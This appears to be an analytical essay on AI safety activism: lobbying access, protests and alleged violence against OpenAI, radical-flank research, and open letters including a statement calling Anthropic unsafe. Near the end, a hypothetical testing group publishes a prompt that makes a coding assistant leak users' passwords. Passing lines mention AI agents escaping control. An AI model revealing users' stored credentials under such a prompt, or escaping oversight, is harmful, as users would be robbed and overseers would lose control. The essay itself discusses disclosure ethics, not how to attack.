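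Most of the evidence of better access concerns legislators, but the critics' fears apply at least as much to ministers and their advisers. According to lgonza and the co-author, industry representatives outnumbered all others by almost nine to one in meetings about AI at the British department responsible for technology. That imbalance may have nothing to do with ControlAI. The government publishes records of ministers' meetings, so somebody could check whether other safety groups met ministers less often after ControlAI's campaign began. The same check isn't possible for ordinary MPs, because they do not have to disclose whom they meet.

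## Protest, disruption and violence

Some campaigners doubt that books and briefings will stop the AI companies in time. They have held hunger strikes outside offices, marched, blocked doors and interrupted conferences. Their conduct affects other groups, because journalists and opponents often treat everyone who fears AI as one movement. This mattered more after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat in November 2025, and more still after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026.

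### Three groups and their rules

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute inspired its name, and the institute is now its largest single funder (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). PauseAI organises marches and petitions, lobbies politicians, and forbids its members to break the law. Its American branch is a separate organisation run by Holly Elmore, who says it vets volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views.

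Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after splitting from PauseAI. They wanted to break the law non-violently to draw attention to the danger, and Elmore says she "kicked them out". Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on building AI that matches or surpasses people. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut, as Morgan (2026) describes in the online magazine UnHerd. The group writes on its website that non-violent resistance is "the only answer".

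Stop AI also hoped to use the resulting court cases to tell a jury about the threat of extinction. In November 2025 a member of its legal defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Altman and served him with a subpoena to appear at the trial of protesters who had blocked OpenAI's front door.

Pull the Plug is the newest of the three. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded it in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. It demands legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. A Guardian article from October 2026, republished by Formosa Deportiva, says it has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and is backed by an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry. Its members take direct action, mainly by interrupting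 industry events. They care about jobs, surveillance and data centres as much as extinction, so Pull the Plug is only loosely an AI safety organisation, though the public may not notice the difference.

### Hunger strikes, marches and interruptions

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He asked the company to stop racing towards general intelligence, and for 30 days he took only vitamins and electrolytes. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Several publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

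In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi explained that he went on strike because a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him and he thought companies give way only to people who come back every day and are "actually being annoying". A hunger strike puts the striker at risk but doesn't obstruct anyone else, so other safety groups had little reason to complain about these two. The Anthropic strike was not a Stop AI action. By Morgan's account, Reichstadter had left the group in August after internal disputes, though Stop AI later said it had removed him.

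PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised a march in London in late February 2026. About 300 people attended at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. It was the largest protest against AI that Britain had seen, and PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people. The marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Google, briefly stopped traffic on a main road, and finished with discussions in small groups. PauseAI's speakers talked about existential risk, while many in the crowd had come because data centres use water or because AI companies had trained on their illustrations.

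The crowds in San Francisco were smaller. In March 2026, Trazzi's Stop the AI Race protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office, where Elmore and Nate Soares of MIRI spoke. The protesters asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if everyone else did too, a much more modest demand than a ban. Another rally under the same name took place outside the Dreamforce technology conference on the morning of Thursday 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. PauseAI had gained 681 volunteers in the week of his warning, but Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen protesters.

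Pull the Plug's protests need far fewer people. In September one of its members stood on a chair at an AI event in London and told the panel that people were frightened to hear of a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years. She complained that nobody had got to vote on it, and staff removed her, according to the Turkish news site Mynet's *Yapay zeka etkinliğinde salon bir anda karıştı!*. A clip of the protest received 153,000 likes on Instagram. In October a team of four went to a hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to address a dinner. Two unfurled a banner and shouted while a third filmed, until people at the event wrestled them out.

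Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation and had marched with Pull the Plug in February, does not want campaigners to copy the climate protesters who glued themselves to roads. He told the Guardian that such direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray their opponents as criminals. Nobody can yet check this prediction about reputation against the interruptions in London, which took up a few minutes of their targets' time.

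Blocking a company's doors is a more serious step, and courts have treated it that way. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters. The Guardian describes her as the first anti-AI protester believed to have been jailed for direct action, although San Francisco's county jail had booked Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly breaching a court order to stay off OpenAI's premises.

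Stop AI's blockades are unilateralist in a fairly plain sense. Its founders knew that PauseAI objected to lawbreaking, because they had parted over it, but still used a tactic that could affect PauseAI's reputation. But one group's objection doesn't show that a significant minority of informed people expected significant harm, which is the test that 80,000 Hours proposes. Blockades are also easy to stop if they turn out to be a mistake.

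### The lockdown of November 2025

In autumn 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. He began to move the group away from talking only about extinction, because he thought that people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down". Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning meeting in November. Kirchner then allegedly assaulted Hall during a dispute. According to Goldman, Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence during that dispute.

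Callers told the police that Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026. The accusations against him therefore rest on what the callers and his former colleagues have said.

Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence. Stop AI has since said that it removed both its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to non-violence "in both actions and statements". Five people now share the leadership.

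### The attack of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, and security staff put the fire out. Less than an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors say he carried out the attack, then tried to break the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

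The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) sets out the allegations against the defendant. Officers say they found him with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document entitled "Your Last Warning". According to the complaint, the document called for killing AI company heads and investors, listed names and addresses, and included an admission of an attempt to kill Altman. Court filings also say he warned of "impending extinction".

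Moreno-Gama had belonged to PauseAI's public Discord server for about two years. PauseAI wrote in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had posted 34 messages there, held no role, attended no events and received no support. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. Goldman quotes a December 2025 post in which he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual for banned users, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them.

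He had also joined Stop AI's public forum some months before the attack. Stop AI says he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

Both groups condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz wrote that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing does more damage to a cause. Transformer, however, found people on Reddit and Instagram who joked about the attack or asked where they could donate towards bail. Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have contributed to the attack, though he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

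Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges are attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, which carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm and the attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years respectively. The federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy.

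His public defender says he was suffering from acute psychosis and had no desire to harm anyone. She has called the case "a property crime at best". A judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public, Courthouse News reported. In June police were trying to identify a woman who had called his hotel and might have helped him.

At the latest reported hearing, on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. His lawyer said the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had convicted him at that stage.

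### What an organisation answers for

After the attack, some commentators called the accused a "PauseAI activist", and some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics in general of inspiring political violence, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported. These charges conflate very different relationships.

| Conduct | Link to an organisation | What the organisation did |
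|---|---|---|
| Blocking OpenAI's doors | Stop AI protesters following its policy | Defended the action in public |
| Alleged threat to OpenAI staff | Co-founder of Stop AI | Says it removed him; condemned violence |
| Remark about burning down AI labs | Employee of the Center for AI Safety | Parted ways with him |
| Alleged firebombing of Altman's home | User of public chats run by PauseAI and Stop AI | PauseAI had warned him once and later banned him; Stop AI had told him its rule |

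An organisation is fully responsible for what it decides to do. Stop AI planned its blockades and claimed credit for them, so it must also accept blame for any harm they do to others in the field. PauseAI shares responsibility for the London march, including the stopped traffic, but that does not make it responsible for what Pull the Plug did at a hotel eight months later.

An organisation's responsibility for a member's conduct depends on how much authority it gave that person, what warning it had and how it reacted. Stop AI bears more responsibility for Kirchner, a founder, than it would for a newcomer. But the alleged threat violated the group's central rule, and the group cut ties with him. It is unclear from public accounts when its leaders first heard him question non-violence and how quickly they told anyone outside the group. Most fair criticism of the leaders would depend on those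 facts.

After the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement, clips surfaced of a podcast in which he had said that the "proper reaction" would be for people to go to the AI companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the technology down. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. It could be blamed for not checking his past statements before hiring him, but hardly for its response.

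Moreno-Gama had little connection to either group. He sent 34 messages in two years, fewer than two a month, and anyone could join either forum. Both groups had rules against violence and enforced them. The rules may have protected the groups better than they protected Altman, since someone who learns that he cannot discuss violence in a forum may stop posting there. Moderators could reasonably report a serious warning sign to the police, but the messages described so far probably did not amount to one.

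Even excellent moderation would not remove the risk of violence. Suppose that 10,000 people believe AI will probably kill everyone, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning violent in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the number of believers doubles, the chance rises to 86%, even though the average believer is no more dangerous. As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most extreme person, and an organisation's rules do not bind people who never joined it. The comparison is loose, because the theory concerns honest errors of judgment, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was psychotic.

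Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, thinks the organisations bear some responsibility even for what strangers do. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that young, anxious followers can become radicalised without anyone calling for violence. She considers the November lockdown a warning that the movement ignored.

Her argument has some force. The accused allegedly wrote about extinction, so the belief seems to have played some part in what he is charged with, whatever his state of mind. But the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war. If stating the danger is irresponsible, they share the blame, and nobody could responsibly warn the public of a catastrophe that others might be tempted to prevent by force. It would be fairer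 to ask whether a speaker used violent language, claimed more certainty than the evidence supports, or left listeners with no peaceful way to help.

Mauro Lubrano, an academic who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He pointed to the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who opposed new machinery and, in his account, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would still exist but would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made it more important to give people "something other than violence to do".

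This defence serves the interests of the groups that make it, and Moreno-Gama had found two of them before the attack. The climate movement gives it some support, however. Transformer points out that if such messages reliably turned people violent, decades of warnings about climate change should have led to more attacks on oil executives. By the autumn of 2026, other attacks had occurred with no reported link to any safety organisation. Vandals in Montreal broke windows at Mila, an AI institute, and anarchist or far-left groups had claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. Lubrano expects anti-AI violence to become more common if governments do not meet demands for accountability.

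### Does a radical wing hurt or help?

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and many people in AI safety assume that this flank does harm. The writer Anton Leicht argues that building a popular movement exposes reasonable organisations to association with "perceived crackpot protesters". Elmore experienced some of this in April. She flew to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, journalists were asking her about the firebombing.

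Others think that radicals make moderates look reasonable and get people talking about the problem. The best experimental evidence for this is *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). In two online experiments, on animal rights and on climate, people supported a moderate group more when they also read about one that used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

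A survey of real protests supports the same conclusion. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Something else could have caused both changes.

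Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on that survey, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked its methods, and the group concluded that it had failed. But according to the lab's research, the protests made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups then won changes in policy. Rogers does not think a radical flank always helps, and she said that violence in particular can "bring the whole movement down".

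Historical research supports her caution. Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015) examined large non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that armed groups fighting for the same cause gave them no general advantage and tended to reduce participation. Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that non-violent black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

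These findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. The experiments measured how much people liked a moderate organisation, while the historical studies measured whether campaigns grew and won. A person can think better of Friends of the Earth while becoming less willing to vote for the policies it supports. Together, the studies suggest that non-violent disruption can sometimes help moderates, and that violence is more likely to harm the cause than help it, even where it makes moderates more popular.

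It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. The contrast works only if people can tell the groups apart, and they may struggle to do so with PauseAI and Stop AI, which have similar names and a shared history and campaign on a subject most voters have only recently noticed. Insulate Britain had one specific demand that moderate groups could put to ministers. AI's critics want different things, including a pause, a permanent ban and citizens' assemblies, so the attention one group wins may do little for another group's proposal.

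Events since April have so far given the pessimists little support. PauseAI's recruitment rose about fourfold in August and September, and legislators became more interested in the danger. But escaped AI agents and Coxon's resignation explain most of that, and might have hidden a smaller loss of goodwill. The attack also hurt nobody. If it had killed Altman or a member of his family, the groups whose forums the accused had used would probably have had a much harder year.

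## Open letters, from the 2023 pause letter to the MisAnthropic Statement

The organiser of an open letter chooses the wording, the release date and the people to invite. Most of those invited have little say in the content and can only sign or decline. The need for signatures can therefore make a letter seem less unilateral than it is, especially compared with a blockade.

A signature shows that someone agrees with a text, but not that they considered whether publishing it that week would help or harm other people working on the same problem. A hundred signatures are therefore not the kind of majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggest as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Readers also rarely learn how many people declined to sign. An organiser who invites 110 people and one who invites 1,000 could each publish 100 names, although 900 of the second group did not sign.

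An open letter may affect even those who do not sign it. A company attacked in a letter may become warier of every safety group that needs access to its models, and officials may mistake a letter from a few well-known organisations for the opinion of the whole field.

### Two letters from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but none of the leading labs paused. The letter also angered researchers who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that these researchers thought it focused too much on speculative risks. They had not signed it, and some feared that talk of future catastrophe would draw regulators and funders away from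 their own work.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Three Anthropic leaders besides Amodei also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). In an EA Forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the organisers said they hoped to open discussion of AI's most severe risks.

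Some organisers write a text and then look for people who will sign it. Others first ask the signatories they most want what they would sign, then revise the wording until nobody important objects. One forum participant recalls that CAIS spent quite a while revising its one-sentence statement in this way. The heads of rival labs could accept the result partly because it contained no specific request.

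In the Gizmodo article *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) describes CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, as having a history of uniting people around agreeable but meaningless statements. That seems unfair to this statement, because campaigners have made good use of it. The text that ControlAI asks British legislators to support refers to its warning, which would carry less weight without the company heads' names.

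The one-sentence extinction statement also satisfied at least one of CAIS's critics. This forum commenter complained that Hendrycks, by naming his organisation after the whole field, was using up credibility that other people had built, in ways they could not check. The commenter made an exception for the statement because they thought almost everyone in the field would endorse it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and Tegmark's two camps

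In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. One person who helped circulate the text before publication said they had done so secretly, and thought the organisers had secured some of the best-known signatories first. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, invited the heads of all the American frontier labs to sign, and none did.

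Tegmark then wrote on LessWrong that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. He said Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it wants its own company or country to build it first, while Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. He associated Camp A with voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines. People from both camps had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Tegmark said a key goal of the new text was to make more people aware of the difference between the camps.

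Some readers disliked this. One worried that naming the groups would make them more real and leave less room for nuanced views. Another complained that Tegmark did not seem to understand the view, held by many people in the field, that the world should try for global coordination while researchers also prepare for a rushed outcome, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. A third, who had signed the extinction statement, liked the new text's condition about scientific consensus but would not endorse making such an important decision by polls or a vote.

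An OpenAI employee refused for different reasons, saying that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy. In response to general complaints about definitions, Tegmark said that experts and legislators could work out the details once there was political will for a ban.

Others welcomed the division. One signatory argued that people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it carefully have very different aims, and that an alliance that hides this helps only the builders. This argument has some merit, because a minister who hears that "AI safety experts" support a policy would want to know whether they work for a company that hopes to sell the technology.

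But two camps were too few to describe people's positions even in 2025, and later events have made the division less clear. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are building advanced AI but want a slowdown to be possible. Amodei has since proposed a shared slowdown while continuing to compete. Bristow and colleagues had warned about sorting people into camps before Tegmark wrote his post. They argue that exclusive groups make stereotyping easier and leave fewer "surprising validators", whose unexpected agreement helps each side understand the other.

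The Statement on Superintelligence also affected people who did not sign it. Once its organisers presented it as a test of which side someone was on, a researcher who declined over one clause could look like a supporter of the AI race. The extinction statement had not put anyone in that position.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. Its title borrows an insult that Elon Musk often uses for the company.

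In the three-sentence MisAnthropic Statement, the signatories write that Anthropic is trying to be the first to build AI that improves itself, although the company warns that such systems could escape human control or leave too much power in a few hands. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". In a short preamble, they say they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation to further its commercial and political ambitions.

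The website lists 92 signatories. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal. Ten belong to MIRI, CAIS, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the two PauseAI organisations. Several of these ten, including Connor Leahy, have faced complaints about their own conduct.

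The most unexpected signatory is Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Émile Torres, a philosopher and perhaps that movement's best-known critic, also signed. Bristow and colleagues might count both as surprising validators. Dellinger, however, thinks the organisers kept the text so vague that almost anyone could feel comfortable signing it. He reports that Verdon fears Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on others, which is not what Nate Soares of MIRI fears.

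Some signatories may also have had commercial motives. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though he left in August 2025. xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents a data centre to Anthropic, so people connected with xAI would not obviously gain from damaging Anthropic.

### Who organised it

CAIS described its role modestly in its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), saying that it had joined "a rare coalition" in signing. Journalists described a larger role. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that CAIS had organised the statement, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* called CAIS the statement's publisher. *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, noted that nobody is credited with writing the statement.

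The evidence supports the journalists. Both contact addresses on the statement's website, including the one for the media, belong to CAIS. Hendrycks also wrote afterwards about groups that "told us privately" what they thought of the text, which suggests that CAIS had approached them. CAIS therefore almost certainly ran the campaign, though others may have helped write the text. It could easily have named itself on the website as the organiser. Readers would have known who chose the words and the date, and groups with complaints would have known where to send them.

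The date was good for getting attention but less useful for warning investors, since banks normally take most orders for a new share offering before trading begins. Exame also points out that the text makes no specific request of investors. Tegmark did so separately, telling The National that people should think twice about buying the shares before they risked "the lives of their loved ones".

### How accurate the charges are

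CAIS supported the text with three more detailed charges. One is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's stock market filing supports this. According to Mint, the company wrote of a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude can help build the next, potentially giving it an edge over competitors. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic boasts about this "in private", but the filing is public. Anthropic has also publicly explained why it warns about a technology while building it, using the same argument for careful developers at the frontier that it has made for years. The signatories have good reasons to reject that argument.

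CAIS also charges that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic did weaken the policy, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change and published its reasons. Exame reports that Anthropic still says it will consider a delay if it leads the race and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Critics can reply that Anthropic's restraint now depends on whether it is ahead.

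The remaining charge, about lobbying, is harder to judge. CAIS says Anthropic resisted several safety bills, including SB 1047 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, and privately argued that federal rules should override state ones. Exame found a more complicated record. Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. A year later Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to be open about their safety practices. CAIS thinks this fits a pattern of backing rules the company can already meet and resisting those that would limit its plans.

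CAIS's supporters gained better evidence in October 2026, when a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices leaked. The draft would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended it in remarks that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length. Cimino said Congress should override state law on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise the wording to match this view. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was nowhere near such a standard. The draft's wording supports the charge that Anthropic sought weaker rules than its public position implied, but does not show that it did so out of self-interest.

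The phrase "self-serving regulation" also hides a disagreement among the signatories. CAIS objects that the rules Anthropic prefers are too weak, while Verdon objects to rules strict enough to shut out competitors. Both could sign because the text does not specify which regulation it means. Each would probably object to the law the other wants, though readers who see their names together may think they agree about what Anthropic did wrong.

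Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had answered similar criticism a few weeks earlier, in an exchange with the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises. Calvin's complaints included the change to the scaling policy, the leaked bill, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions that included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and its dispute with the Pentagon.

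Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, although he thinks circumstances forced some of them. He thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. That judgment seems to fit the evidence better than the statement's conclusion that Anthropic is recklessly trying to amass power. The signatories are mostly right about what Anthropic has done, but at least one word in the three sentences is wrong, and they offer no evidence about Anthropic's motives.

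### The groups that did not sign

On the day of publication, Hendrycks wrote that "numerous AI safety groups" had privately agreed with the statement but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the organisations that ought to hold it to account. He did not name the groups or say how many there were.

The claim is plausible. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's largest donors, were early investors in Anthropic. Groups that test Anthropic's models need its cooperation, and no signatory lists METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research as an affiliation. Most of the safety organisations whose leaders did sign were already campaigning against the labs, so they had less to lose. But a group that evaluates a company's models also has a good professional reason to stay out of public disputes about it. Other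 groups may have disagreed with the text, and CAIS may never have asked some of them to sign.

A similar argument arose over the Statement on Superintelligence. Tegmark reported that somebody at a top company had told him he would have signed if not for the effect on his career. The OpenAI employee who opposed that statement did not believe signatories would suffer, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had faced pushback for signing an earlier petition in favour of SB 1047. His evidence concerns employees of one rich company, though, and a small non-profit with two or three donors has more reason to worry about offending one of them.

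People who agree with a statement may also decline to sign it for reasons unrelated to money. The organisers of another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence, showed it to technical safety researchers and collected objections from those who agreed with it but would not sign. Some disliked an ambiguous term or preferred their own wording. Others did not consider themselves policy experts, or wanted to save the field's limited political influence for a time when it would matter more. The organisers replied that a short text cannot satisfy everyone and that silence also has drawbacks, but they accepted that people should not sign something that misrepresents their views.

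Gizmodo and Exame each named only Nathan Lambert as having refused to sign the MisAnthropic Statement. Lambert, who advocates open weights and is not a safety campaigner, said he believed that Anthropic was seeking power but found the text "too strong for my taste". If the unnamed safety groups had similar reservations, their private agreement may have been less complete than Hendrycks suggested.

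His post has the same weakness as Omega's reports about Conjecture, since readers cannot check unnamed sources. It may also lead people to suspect that any group missing from the list kept quiet for money, and a group that disagreed can clear itself only by defending Anthropic in public.

CAIS could have dealt with the fear more directly. When collecting signatures in 2025, Tegmark invited company employees to email him a promise to sign if a certain number of their colleagues did. The same method could work for organisations. Suppose that ten groups agree with a text and each will sign only if at least five others do. Nobody will go first if the organiser asks for signatures one at a time, but all ten can sign on the same day if the organiser collects conditional promises in confidence. Even without such a scheme, CAIS could have published how many groups gave fear as their reason and how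 many gave another.

### Consultation, accuracy or effect

The theory of the unilateralist's curse favours wide consultation, which is the right standard for some letters. The extinction statement was valuable as evidence of what leading scientists and company heads believed. It would have been worth little if CAIS had asked only people who already agreed with it. The same applies to any letter whose authors claim to speak for a profession or a field.

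The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement spoke only for themselves, and requiring wider agreement could have perverse results. If Hendrycks is right that some groups stayed silent because they depended on Anthropic's goodwill or on donors close to it, requiring their consent would have given the company an indirect veto over criticism of itself, as in a spoiler case. If he is wrong and they stayed silent because they thought the letter harmful, their reluctance was evidence an organiser should take seriously. Only CAIS knows what each group said, and it had already decided it wanted to publish.

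A letter's effects are a poor basis for judging it, because organisers cannot know them beforehand and outsiders struggle to measure them later. Dellinger doubted that the MisAnthropic Statement would hurt the share offering, and the Associated Press reported that the shares closed their first day up 17%. Anthropic announced a six-week training delay twelve days after the statement appeared, but it had already disclosed a delay in its October filing, so the signatories cannot take credit for the delay.

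Evidence of harm to other groups is just as thin. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile opinion piece, used the statement to argue that Anthropic and its critics both want to take power away from ordinary people. It cites MIRI's proposal to put AI chips in monitored facilities as an example, but MIRI is asking for a treaty, which governments can refuse. The piece also attacks organisations that signed, so it does not show that the statement hurt those that did not sign.

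Accuracy is a better standard for a letter that accuses someone. The organiser can check the wording before publication, and readers can check it afterwards without access to private conversations. Consultation still helps, because people who disagree with a draft are most likely to find its mistakes. A sceptical reader such as Lambert might have persuaded CAIS to delete "quietly" and specify which regulation it meant. Verdon or CAIS's own staff might then have been unable to sign, but readers would have learned more from the remaining names about what the signatories believed.

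## How critics and defenders judge gravity and trustworthiness

How grave an organisation's act was and how far others can trust it in future are separate questions, but critics often confuse them. Honest, careful people can do something very harmful, and a deceptive group may never do anything that matters much. People need to judge gravity when deciding what to repair and what to discourage, and trustworthiness when deciding whether to give an organisation money, staff or confidential information.

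To illustrate the standards, suppose that a small group called Lantern tests AI models for weaknesses. It finds a prompt that makes a coding assistant with two million users reveal the passwords stored on their computers. Four other testing groups have found the same flaw, and all five have told the developer, which needs three more weeks to repair it.

Lantern's published policy is to keep a flaw secret for 90 days after reporting it. On day 69 it publishes the prompt because a parliamentary committee will vote two days later on a bill requiring independent testing, and Lantern thinks a vivid demonstration will win the vote. It had asked two of the other groups, and both told it to wait. The developer rushes out a repair in four days, but by then thieves have robbed 3,000 people.

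### How grave was the act?

The 3,000 thefts are a poor measure of how grave Lantern's act was, because Lantern had no control over whether the developer took a day or the full three weeks to finish the repair. Critics who judge by results let luck decide how harshly they treat a group, and one that is treated leniently because it was lucky may try again. It is fairer to judge Lantern by what a careful group would have expected on day 69.

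Reversibility matters because people can correct a mistake only if they can undo it. Lantern can delete its post but not the copies that others have made. The developer could still end most of the danger by repairing the assistant, so an act can be permanent without its effects lasting. Waiting can also close off options, as staying silent would have done if the committee would not consider another such bill for five years. Critics who apply this standard only to action will tend to favour whoever wants to do nothing.

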